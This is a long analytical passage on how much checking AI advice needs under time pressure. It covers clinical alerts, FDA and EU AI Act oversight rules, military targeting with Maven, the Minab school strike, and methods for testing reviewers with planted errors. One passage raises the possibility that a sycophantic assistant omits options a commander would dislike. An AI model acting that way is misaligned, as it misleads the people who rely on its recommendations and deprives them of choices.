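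The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which sets safety conditions for hospitals paid by Medicare, investigated in 2018. In its inspection report, the agency faulted the nurse's actions and also faulted the hospital, in particular for giving staff no clear guidance on monitoring patients after a drug of this kind. In 2022 a Tennessee jury convicted the nurse, RaDonda Vaught, of criminally negligent homicide and of gross neglect of an impaired adult.

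The override was meant for emergencies, and nobody needed the sedative within seconds. But Vaught told the state nursing board that staff used the override every day, even to get a bag of fluids. Emergency overrides usually deteriorate this way. When the normal route is slow or broken, people use the emergency one for routine work, and by the time someone makes a real mistake, the extra step no longer makes them pause.

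Later review can't save the patient in such a case, but it could have shown months earlier that staff were using the override routinely. This works only if there are few enough overrides for someone to read. If a ward produces hundreds a week, the reviewer should start by asking why the normal route fails. A review that mainly looks for someone to punish would give staff a reason to hide their workarounds.

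A hard stop on paralysing drugs would have created a different danger, because doctors need them immediately to put a breathing tube into some patients. Asking for a third letter would have been a faster safeguard, since "VER" doesn't match vecuronium and typing one more letter takes less than a second. An emergency override for a critique model should also be quick, and it should open only the action the user has named.

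### Choosing between a hard and a soft stop

The two cases went wrong in opposite directions, and the break-even rule can be adapted to show when each danger is greater. Let g be the share of the critique's objections that are right, and s the share of those that users would heed at a soft stop. A hard stop also prevents the errors that users would have waved through. In exchange, it holds up every sound plan that the critique wrongly objects to, for the T seconds it takes to get a release. With L the loss from a wrong decision and c the cost of a second's delay, as before, the hard stop is better if:

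g × (1 − s) × L > (1 − g) × c × T

Suppose users act on 20% of correct objections, about the rate at which Penda's clinicians fully followed red warnings in the randomised trial. Each second of delay adds a loss of 0.001L for a stable patient and 0.01L for a deteriorating one. The table gives the longest release time at which the hard stop is still better.

| Objections that are right | Stable patient | Deteriorating patient |
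|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 hours | 12 minutes |
| 36% | 450 s | 45 s |
| 9% | 79 s | 8 s |

If a release takes a 60-second phone call, the hard stop is worthwhile for a stable patient in every row, though only barely in the last. For a deteriorating patient, it is worthwhile only if more than about 43% of the objections are right. The figures are invented, and the formula overstates the hard stop's value because it assumes that someone answers the phone and always decides correctly. At night, or when the only pharmacist is busy, T has no upper limit, which is roughly what happened to the four patients in Philadelphia.

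A hard stop therefore suits a short list of actions that are almost never right, such as a tenfold overdose, but not a language model's open-ended objections. Even then, there must be a way to override it in the time available, such as having a second clinician in the room confirm the order.

### Changing the default instead of interrupting

Sometimes a designer can avoid the choice by making the safer action the easier one. The University of Rochester's hospitals had a pop-up that prompted staff to order infection precautions for patients with possible COVID. It was their most frequent interruptive alert, appearing 8,206 times in a typical week. *Addressing Alert Fatigue by Replacing a Burdensome Interruptive Alert* describes three attempts to improve it.

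The first change added a button for staff who weren't caring for the patient. It made things worse because the button only closed the pop-up, which came back when the same person next opened the chart. The second raised the threshold from one symptom to two. That cut the number of alerts, but the share of symptomatic inpatients with precautions ordered fell from 23% to 14%. Finally, the hospitals removed the pop-up everywhere except in outpatient clinics. Instead, when a doctor ordered a COVID test and marked the patient as symptomatic, the software added the precautions to the same order.

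Alerts fell to 1,449 a week, and the share of patients with precautions rose to 61%. The precautions order had come an average of 19.7 minutes after the test order, and now came 1.3 minutes before it. The shift was immediate and large, but some of the improvement may have had other causes, because there was no control group and COVID was changing at the time.

The new design was unobtrusive, but it had more force than a passive notice because the precautions applied unless the doctor actively refused them. That works when the default has little downside and is nearly always right, as with isolating a symptomatic patient. If a critique model silently replaced the planned dose with its own, the ease of accepting the default would lead to automation bias. In uncertain cases, it would be safer to keep the original plan in place and offer the alternative one click away.

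### When the check hasn't finished

The rules so far apply only when a check has raised an objection. If the deadline arrives before the check finishes, the system can release the advice marked as unchecked, withhold it, or fall back on a standard procedure. Designers should choose among these in advance, because otherwise a hard stop with no time limit will withhold the advice by accident.

The choice depends mainly on how often each alternative is wrong. Releasing unchecked advice makes sense when the advice is usually better than what the user would do alone, as it was in the timed alien experiment. Releasing it also makes sense for actions that someone can reverse, such as starting an infusion. The label should name the missing check ("dose not checked") so the user knows what to check. None of the experiments described earlier tested whether people in a hurry treat labelled advice differently,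 so a designer shouldn't count on the label to prevent many errors.

Withholding the advice is better when the advice is poor and the user decides well without it, as with the sepsis physicians, whose decisions without AI were better than the model's recommendations. It also suits an irreversible action that can wait. But it only works if the user hasn't already read the advice, since hiding it afterward doesn't remove its anchoring effect. The user also needs time to decide alone, so the system has to abandon the check while enough of the time budget is left, and tell the user it has done so.

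A standard procedure is the best fallback if one fits the case, as for cardiac arrest, and can be completed in the time available. The crew of Flight 1549 did not have time to finish their checklist.

The best default can depend on why the check is late. A check may be late because the case is difficult, as with the laboratory samples on which Claude took longest. Suppose the advice is wrong 10% of the time overall but 25% of the time when the check is late, and the standard procedure is wrong 15% of the time. The advice is better on average, but the procedure is better when the check is late, which is when the system has to choose between them. If the check is late because the network failed, the delay is unrelated to the patient, and the 10% figure still applies. Software can usually distinguish a lost connection from a model that is still reasoning, so it can have a different default for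 each.

### The legal position in the United States

No rule in the FDA's guidance tells a hospital which kind of stop to use. The guidance deals with an earlier question, whether the software is a medical device and so falls under the agency's oversight. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and isn't legally binding. It interprets a 2016 law that exempts decision-support software meeting four criteria:

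1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from measuring devices.
2. It works with medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

At the FDA's March 2026 town hall, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, officials explained that time pressure, which used to count under both the third and fourth criteria, now counts only under the fourth. The change has a limited practical effect because software must meet all four criteria, and the agency still holds that a critical, time-sensitive decision leaves too little time for review. An alarm for stroke or sepsis is a device, as is software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours,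 although the officials added that not every prediction over 24 hours fails. Use in acute care does not by itself determine whether software is a device, and software built on a language model can qualify for the exemption if the professional can actually review its reasoning.

The January revision also relaxed the third criterion. Software that gives a single recommendation would normally fail it, but the FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. The change doesn't extend to urgent uses. For example, it covers software that assigns patients with chronic back pain to a treatment pathway, but the same software is still regulated as a device when used for acute back pain after an injury.

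A company is unlikely to make an urgent use exempt under the fourth criterion by adding a critique model. The critique may improve the decision, but it takes up some of the time the doctor has for review. A hard stop might also fall outside the exemption, which doesn't cover software intended to replace or direct the professional's judgement. The agency lists ordinary drug-interaction notices as exempt, provided that they also meet the fourth criterion. A notice that refuses the order looks more like a directive, though the guidance doesn't discuss that case.

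The FDA offers little evidence for its claim that automation bias increases when action is urgent. It cites one conference paper from 2004, and the results of later experiments conflict with that claim. The agency's narrower claim, that someone with seconds to act can't review the basis of a recommendation, is much easier to accept.

More rules may follow. In August 2026 the agency published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that changes no policy. According to Lenz (2026) in *Regulating a Moving Target*, the paper's approach would rate the risk of such a device on two scales. The first runs from software that only informs, through software that directs or takes actions under supervision, to software that acts alone. The second is the harm that follows from relying on a wrong output. Comments closed on 19 October. The agency's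 priorities for the fiscal year that began that month include draft guidance on generative AI, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

### The legal position in the European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias, which overseers must be able to remain aware of, particularly when the system gives recommendations for people to decide on.

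High-risk systems include those that prioritise emergency calls, dispatch ambulances or triage emergency patients, as well as many AI medical devices. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

Article 14 doesn't require a critique model or set a minimum time for reflection. A soft stop or an emergency override fits it easily. But if the critique model is part of the high-risk system, its objection is also an output, and a hard stop that nobody can lift would seem to conflict with the power to disregard that output. Letting a second person release the stop avoids this conflict. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so a junior analyst who isn't allowed to overrule the machine would be a poor choice.

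The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to the listed uses, such as emergency dispatch, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Because the amendment changes the deadlines, a provider should take its date from the current consolidated text of the Act, not the version published in 2024.

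## Balancing tempo and deliberation in military decisions

The AI Act does not cover military systems, so armed forces largely decide for themselves how much checking an AI recommendation needs. Their doctrine treats delay as a serious disadvantage. A patient may get worse while a doctor thinks, but a military opponent can also use the time to move, hide or attack.

### The case for tempo

In military use, tempo is the speed of deciding and acting relative to the opponent. According to *Warfighting* (MCDP 1), the U.S. Marine Corps' main statement of doctrine, an army can gain an advantage by operating faster than the enemy, much as it can by manoeuvring to a better position. If it stays faster, the enemy ends up reacting to situations that no longer exist.

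*Warfighting* tells commanders to pick a promising option with an acceptable risk and act on it before the enemy acts, rather than agonise over a perfect solution. *Being Faster*, a chapter of the U.S. Marine Corps' tactics manual, applies the same thinking to work behind the front line, such as repairing a vehicle overnight instead of in two days. The chapter also says that tempo depends on acting at the right moment, which can mean waiting.

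Neither text estimates how much a second of delay matters in a given situation. A 20-second check could be fatal when a missile is approaching a ship, but it makes no difference to a convoy that needs three hours to get into position.

The US Army's planning manual, FM 5-0, is more specific about which steps to cut when time is short. In the full process, a staff analyses the mission, develops several courses of action, tests each against the enemy's likely reactions, and compares them before the commander chooses. To save time, the commander can limit the number of options. The Army considers developing only one option the fastest method and reserves it for when time is severely limited. If a plan needs changing during an operation, the commander and staff can use a quicker procedure, in which they skip the formal comparison and look for an acceptable solution instead of the best one.

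A hurried staff drops the steps most likely to expose a bias. Developing a second option lets the commander compare it with the first, and playing out the enemy's reaction tests the assumptions behind a plan.

The Army has a good reason for dropping them, because the more time a headquarters spends planning, the less time its units have to prepare. Its rule of thumb is that a headquarters should use a third of the available time and leave two-thirds to the units below it. If an attack is 12 hours away and three levels of command each follow the rule, the unit that carries out the attack has about three and a half hours to prepare.

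AI might ease this trade-off. If software can draft and test a second option in a minute, even a hurried staff can consider one.

### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The time available for a check also depends on when the staff learns of the target. US joint doctrine calls targeting deliberate when the staff knows about a target early enough to schedule a strike, usually days ahead. Dynamic targeting covers targets that appear too late for the schedule, such as a missile launcher that comes out of hiding. The staff then has to find the target, fix its position, track it, choose a weapon, strike and assess the result, sometimes within minutes.

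Before a scheduled strike on a bunker, analysts can compare satellite images from different years, ask another agency what the building is for and give a lawyer the whole file. Even the slowest audit estimated earlier, at about nine minutes, would not delay the strike. But if a launcher is going to drive away in ten minutes, the same audit would use up almost all the time available to strike it.

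Target labels can mislead about how much time there is to decide. A drone crew may watch a "dynamic" target for hours, while a staff with a thousand scheduled targets may have only minutes for each. The 2021 Kabul strike roughly fits the first case, and the 2026 Minab strike the second.

### The Vincennes and the TADMUS display

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting small Iranian boats, and its captain had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire on the aircraft. Intelligence had warned of an unusual attack around the 4 July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had just left. Crew members mistook the airliner for an F-14 and reported that it was descending towards them, although the ship's system recorded it climbing.

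The Navy's investigation concluded that stress and "scenario fulfillment" may have played a major role. The crew expected an attack and unconsciously distorted the data to fit that expectation, a form of confirmation bias. The ship's displays already showed the correct altitude, so more data would not have helped much.

The Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. In its early tests, experienced officers made some of the same errors. They misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and some kept their first threat assessment throughout a scenario regardless of new information.

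*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the display that the programme built in response. The display plotted each aircraft's height and distance over time and showed with an arrow whether it was climbing. One panel, "Basis for Assessment", served as a counter-evidence section. It listed the evidence for and against the current threat assessment, the missing information, and the assumptions an officer had to accept to believe the assessment. For example, if treating an aircraft as a threat meant assuming that it carried a weapon, the officer could send a friendly aircraft to look.

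Eight expert Navy teams tested an early version of the display in a simulator. Each team worked through two crowded, ambiguous peacekeeping scenarios with the display and two without it.

| Measure | Result with the display |
|---|---|
| Critical aircraft and ships identified | More in the early and middle parts of a scenario, no difference late |
| Timely defensive actions against imminent threats | More |
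| Warnings issued, or fire-control radar aimed at a contact | No difference |
| Conversations to clarify the situation | Fewer |

The last row matters for how long checks take, because officers who can see an aircraft's history don't have to ask a colleague for it. A good display can therefore make up for some of the time it takes to read.

These results are less informative about the counter-evidence panel, because Morrison and colleagues lacked the resources to test the panels separately and the officers mostly used the ones that showed an aircraft's status at a glance. The officers rated the counter-evidence panel as a substantial help when the data conflicted and they had time, but the captain of the Vincennes had conflicting data and very little time.

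The teams in the experiment defended themselves sooner against real threats, but Morrison and colleagues don't report whether they fired on fewer harmless aircraft, which is the kind of improvement needed in the Vincennes case. It is encouraging that officers thought the evidence panel would help prevent such mistakes, but the experiments with civilians showed that users' opinions of a check are a poor guide to its effect.

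Morrison and colleagues were already testing a revised version in 1996. It is unclear whether warships ever adopted the evidence panel in that form.

### The Kabul strike and the red team

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 US service members at Kabul airport, US forces were looking for a second attacker in a white Toyota Corolla. They followed one for about eight hours, then destroyed it with a missile. The driver worked for an aid organisation. The strike killed 10 civilians, seven of them children, as Crootof (2026) recalls in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*.

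Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and presented his findings that November. He found no violation of law, but he found confirmation bias, communication breakdowns and errors in execution. The team had interpreted each stop and each container loaded into the car as further evidence of a bomb. Video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, although Said thought someone watching live could easily have missed the child.

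Said recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias, including a red team, a group that challenges the main team's interpretation as it develops. In the Kabul case, a red team could have spent most of the eight hours asking what else the containers might hold, without delaying the strike. It would have had far more trouble responding to the child's presence, since a two-minute warning leaves little time to notice, argue and call off a launch.

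The Pentagon took up the recommendation in its 2022 action plan on civilian harm, which included measures against confirmation bias in targeting, such as red teams. The department created new posts to carry out the plan.

Most of those posts had been cut by 2026. According to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's orders reduced the civilian-harm staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. The team at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, went from ten people to one. Before its next major air campaign, the Pentagon had therefore removed most of the people who would have carried out the main measure prompted by Kabul, so it never properly tested whether that measure was too slow.

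### Maven and the war in Iran

The United States and Israel began that campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with help from the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the software company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven.

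The system puts satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and other data on one map and marks possible targets. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the system also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and drafted courses of action. Anthropic's language model Claude supplied some of its functions. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but it isn't clear whether the model found them or helped staff work through existing lists.

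A serious argument for this kind of speed is that it protects people, since a launcher destroyed in the first hour can't fire at a US base in the second. Speed could also leave more time for judgement. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If software halved the collection time, analysts could use the time saved to spend about 17 times as long on analysis.

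But an organisation can also use the saved time to strike more targets or employ fewer people. According to CSIS, about 20 people using Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000. CSIS says the system can speed up decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour, but its evidence covers only speed and staffing, not how often the targets were right.

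Published accuracy figures for Maven are old, and the system has improved since. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Recognising a truck in an image is also a different task from finding out what a building is used for.

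One thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the US total had reached 5,500 by 11 March, or about 400 a day after the first day. The staff therefore had to approve targets fastest at the start, when they had had the least chance to discover mistakes in their data.

### The Minab school strike

On that first day, two US Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Erfan, citing Bloomberg, reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. KEYT reports that Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

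The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and US databases still listed it as a military site. By 2017, walls separated it from the neighbouring base, and a satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and painted playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database.

#### What AI had to do with it

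Early accounts mostly cleared AI of causing the deadly school strike in Iran. Gizmodo reported that officials had told the New York Times AI was "unlikely" to be the cause, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached the same conclusion from its own sources.

Bloomberg's September investigation, which draws on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review, complicates this by listing overreliance on AI as one cause alongside outdated intelligence and the staff cuts. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blames AI, therefore goes further than the findings it summarises. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the school. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

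The two sets of reports can both be right. The false database entry was years old, so AI need not have produced it. If Bloomberg's sources are correct, AI contributed by leading people to rely on a check that did not exist. That would be an error of omission caused by automation bias, since people took the lack of a warning to mean that the check had found no problem.

The public still doesn't know whether Maven ranked the school as a target, what the reviewers saw on their screens, or how long they looked. KEYT reports that investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. Members of Congress demanded the findings' release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff that the report would stay closed until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, according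 to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which relays another Bloomberg story.

#### Whether there was time to check

Because a school is a fixed site, anyone could have compared its database entry with a recent image months before the war without slowing operations. The time pressure came from the size of the target list and from an order in the last days of February for an extensive assault. Staff had far less time than in earlier conflicts, and Maven helped them condense hours of work on target lists into minutes. The New York Times (2026) reported that information sometimes goes unverified in the opening days of a war.

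No civilian-harm official reviewed the site. The one person left on the team, working 24 hours without sleep, would have had 86 seconds to review each of the 1,000 targets. The original team of ten would have had about 14 minutes per target, long enough to look at a satellite image.

A critique model could have screened the list much faster. At 8 seconds per target, the earlier estimate for a short critique at medium effort, it would take a little over two hours to check 1,000 targets one by one, and far less if it checked many at once. Most of the delay would come from reviewing the targets it flagged. If it wrongly flagged a tenth of the 1,000 and an analyst needed ten minutes to clear each, the reviews would take about 17 hours of work, or less than two hours for a team of ten. The other 900 strikes could go ahead in the meantime.

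The screen would have worked only if the critic model had been given the 2018 image or the 2019 note, and the note was in a separate system. Given only the database entry, the critic would also have labeled the site military. For a failure like this one, connecting the systems would probably help more than adding another model.

After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-reviews the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. Some staff had thought they already had a similar check. There are no public figures on how often the function catches a mistake or wrongly flags a sound target.

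### How much of the saved time a check would use

The US Air Force has compared human and AI planning times in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the two 2025 experiments that produced these comparisons, participants had to work out courses of action, such as which aircraft and weapons should strike which targets.

| Experiment | Human staff | AI tools |
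|---|---|---|
| DASH 2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3 | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans viable | Under 1 minute, 97% viable for the best tool |

The DASH 2 times come from Major General Robert Claude, who told Breaking Defense (2025) that not all of the AI plans would work. The U.S. Air Force's own account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, describes the software as on par with the humans in accuracy, so evidently not all of the human plans would have worked either. One algorithm produced valid recommendations 70% of the time, and a single adjustment would have raised that to more than 90%.

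The DASH 3 results, from the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, look more impressive but are easy to overinterpret. The 97% figure is for the best of several tools. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) notes that the scenario involved several services and went beyond usual Air Force training, which may explain why the humans performed so poorly.

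Taken at face value, the DASH 3 results mean the tools save about 18 minutes per plan. The next table uses the autumn 2026 model speeds given earlier and allows 19 seconds to read a 75-word critique. It also uses the 10 seconds of thought and the 60-second phone call from the invented targeting example.

| Check on one plan | Delay | Share of the 18 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Short critique at medium effort, running time only | 8 s | 0.7% |
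| The same, with reading and reconsidering | 37 s | 3% |
| The same, with a call to the lawyer | 97 s | 9% |
| Three-model audit at maximum effort, running time only | 538 s | 50% |

A short critique takes very little time compared with the old way of planning. A commander who says there is no time for one means that the time saved has already been committed to other uses.

There may be good reasons for that. If the opponent also plans with AI in about a minute, the human staff's 19 minutes is no longer the right comparison, and a 97-second check makes planning take more than twice as long as the opponent's. But planning is only part of the cycle. If the forces need 30 minutes to carry out each plan, the check lengthens the whole cycle from 31 minutes to 32.6, or about 5%.

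The number of plans is a bigger problem. In DASH 2, two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Reading a 75-word critique of each one would take more than an hour and a half per problem. Software would have to narrow the list before a person saw it, and the critique model should then examine only the few plans being seriously considered.

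The value of a check also depends on which errors it can catch. Under the break-even rule, the hypothetical critique model from earlier would do more harm than good for a tool whose plans are wrong only 3% of the time, but it would justify a considerable delay for the algorithm with 70% validity. However, the DASH 3 tools planned around constraints such as fuel, timing and routes, and a plan can satisfy all of those and still send a missile to a school. Checking whether the database identifies the target correctly would address an error that the viability scores don't appear to measure.

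### Options the commander never sees

A critique model examines the plan on the screen, so it may miss a better option that isn't shown. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports US Special Operations Command, argues that this failure is more dangerous than automation bias. In his account of automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. In the triage trap, the system shows a single "best" target, and the commander can only approve or reject it.

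Training commanders to be sceptical of AI helps with bad recommendations, but it won't reveal targets that the software has filtered out. Talbert therefore wants doctrine to specify when a system must show competing explanations, alternative targets or its uncertainty, even if this takes longer.

Human staffs also filter options, for example when they save time by developing a single course of action, but a commander who orders this knows that she has given up the alternatives. When she receives a ranked list from software, she may not know what the ranking left out, and a sycophantic assistant might omit the options she would dislike.

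Talbert's evidence is weaker than his argument. He cites contested reports about Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, and an exercise in which an AI system failed to track a man who had lowered his head and put on a simple disguise. He also discusses the Patriot missile crews who contributed to two shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003, but he concedes that they could see the contradicting evidence. None of this shows how often a good option fails to reach the commander. An army could measure that in exercises by having a separate team list the reasonable options for each problem and counting how many reached the commander.

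He proposes several forms of deliberate friction for decisions that can't be undone:

- The person who finds a target should not be the one who authorises the strike. This takes more people and adds delay, and small units may have to settle for a brief pause or a second look.
- The system should hide its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement.
- Questioning a target should take no more clicks than approving it.
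- The person authorising the strike should state in one sentence why the target meets the criteria at that moment.

The second proposal would probably help less than Talbert expects. The analyst still sees the recommendation before judging it, whereas participants in the timed alien experiment decided first. The one-sentence rationale could become as empty as many of the reasons clinicians give for overriding alerts, and Talbert warns that such measures can become ritual. Making it easier to question a target looks like the best trade-off, because it adds no time unless someone has a doubt.

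Talbert accepts that some safeguards must give way to speed in missile defence or against a swarm of drones, where a delay of seconds can be fatal. He would keep them for deliberate and strategic strikes, where the legal and political stakes are highest and a short delay usually does little harm. The Vincennes shootdown falls between these cases. The crew had minutes to make a defensive decision, and a mistake in either direction could have killed hundreds of people. A display prepared in advance, like the TADMUS panels, suits such a case better than a procedure that begins when the threat appears.

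### The gap in US policy

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, would not require a system like Maven to have any of these safeguards. The 2023 version requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

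The directive covers software that finds or prioritises targets when it is part of a weapon. On an ordinary reading, a separate platform that recommends a target to a person, who then orders the strike through other means, is not a weapon system, even though it may influence who dies as much as a guidance system does.

One reason for drawing the line there is that a person still decides, and the law of war applies to that decision whatever software informed it. Another is that a rule for everything that supports a military decision would also have to cover maps and spreadsheets. Crootof blames the Pentagon rather than AI for preventable targeting mistakes. Her list of earlier disasters, which includes a 2015 strike on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42 people, shows that such mistakes can happen without a language model.

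But human approval is a weak safeguard if the person has no time to use it. On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Attackers are also legally required to take feasible precautions to verify their targets, and what is feasible depends partly on the time available. In *Iran* (2026), a statement on the Minab strike, Human Rights Watch argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. Unlike the captain of the Vincennes, who could not choose when the aircraft would reach his ship, the United States chose the day its campaign began and the number of targets it would strike.

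Extending the directive's testing and approval rules to targeting software would not slow an individual strike, because that work happens before anyone uses the system. A rule for the moment of use, such as a minimum review time per target, would be harder to write. A fixed minimum would be unworkable for an incoming missile, and reviewers could satisfy it by leaving a window open without examining the target. A limit on how many scheduled targets each reviewer may approve in an hour would be easier to enforce, and commanders could suspend it for defensive fire.

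## Testing a system before use and monitoring it afterwards

An organisation should test a check with its own people and equipment before relying on it, even if no policy requires the test.

### What to measure before release

Such a test should measure at least four things:

- the time from the request for advice to the user's decision, at the median and at the 95th percentile (the time within which 95% of cases finish)
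- the share of checks that finish within the time budget
- the share of planted errors that users catch, meaning mistakes that the testers put into the advice on purpose
- the share of sound recommendations that users reject

The clock should run until the user acts, so that it includes reading, thinking and any phone calls.

It takes fairly few cases to show that a check is usually on time. If 59 timed cases in a row finish within the budget, the tester can be 95% confident that at least 95% of similar cases will. A system that was on time in only 95% of cases would rarely manage such a run:

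0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

If one case is late, the tester needs 93 cases in total to be equally confident. The result applies only to conditions like those in the test.

Tests need realistic time pressure, with a simulated patient who gets worse and a senior colleague who doesn't always answer the phone. In the alien experiment, most of the delay from deciding before seeing the AI's advice appeared only when there was a timer. Timed and untimed tests also need separate groups of participants, because habits formed under time pressure can persist.

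### Planting errors in the advice

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind, though without time pressure. In a simulated ward, 38 intensive care physicians each treated six patients with sepsis, represented by mannequins. They chose doses of fluid and a vasopressor, then chose again after seeing advice from a fictitious AI. For two of the six patients, the AI recommended a dangerously high or low dose.

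The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations from reaching the patient (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%). The paper's abstract gives 92%, but that figure also counts requests for a senior opinion. In an emergency the senior doctor may answer too late, so testers should count these requests separately.

The physicians would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If 10% of the advice were wrong, as in the break-even example, they would stop about 34 of every 100 recommendations, and only 8 of those 34 would be wrong. Some physicians may have preferred another reasonable dose, since nobody knows the best one for each sepsis patient. Even so, the 83% figure is far too favourable on its own.

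Even the 83% figure may overstate what would happen in everyday use. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that extreme doses are easier to spot, and the advice was bad for a third of the patients in their study, which is often enough to keep participants alert.

#### How many errors a test needs

The number of planted errors depends on how precise the answer has to be:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / E²

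Here p is the expected catch rate, E is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. For a catch rate of 80% and a margin of 10 percentage points, n is about 61 errors. A 5-point margin requires about 246. If users catch half of the errors, a 10-point margin requires 96.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors carry out 260 simulated consultations, some with an AI assistant, and relied on the assistant's own mistakes instead of planting errors. The doctors adopted its wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 cases, or 57%, but with so few cases the confidence interval is wide, from 43% to 70%. Doctors without the assistant gave the same wrong diagnosis in an estimated 39% of comparable cases, so many of the 29 mistakes would probably have happened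 anyway. A test therefore needs a comparison group that works without the check. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 80%, each group needs about 80 planted errors.

Waiting for natural mistakes is also slow. If a model is wrong in 2% of cases, collecting 61 errors takes about 3,000 cases. Planting an error in every tenth case reduces this to 610 cases, which 20 people could split and finish in about half an hour at a minute per case.

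The formula assumes that answers are independent, but one person's answers are correlated because some people consistently overrely on AI more than others. If each person sees m errors and this correlation is ρ, the required number of errors grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. With an illustrative ρ of 0.1, the test needs 74 errors if each person sees three, and 129 if each person sees twelve. It is therefore better to recruit more people than to test the same people for longer.

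Asking users whether they would have noticed an error is no substitute for testing whether they do. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent on programming tasks and were often highly confident while missing hidden defects in its work.

### Planted threats at airports

For years, airports have tested baggage screeners during live work using threat image projection, in which X-ray software adds stored images of guns, knives and bombs to pictures of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether it was a planted image. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the image. Under EU rules, screeners who find too few of these images have to retrain.

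Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many images it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones. Their measure was reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. In the first half-year, a reliability of 0.7 took 93 images per screener. A standard formula predicts what happens with k times as many:

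r₂ = k × r₁ / [1 + (k − 1) × r₁]

Raising the reliability of a screener's score from 0.7 to 0.8 takes 1.71 times as many images, or about 159 in total. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the screener.

The scores also predicted how well screeners detected real prohibited items that auditors tried to smuggle past them. But screeners found only 79% of those items, a lower rate than for the planted images. A hospital should likewise expect its staff to catch fewer real errors than planted ones.

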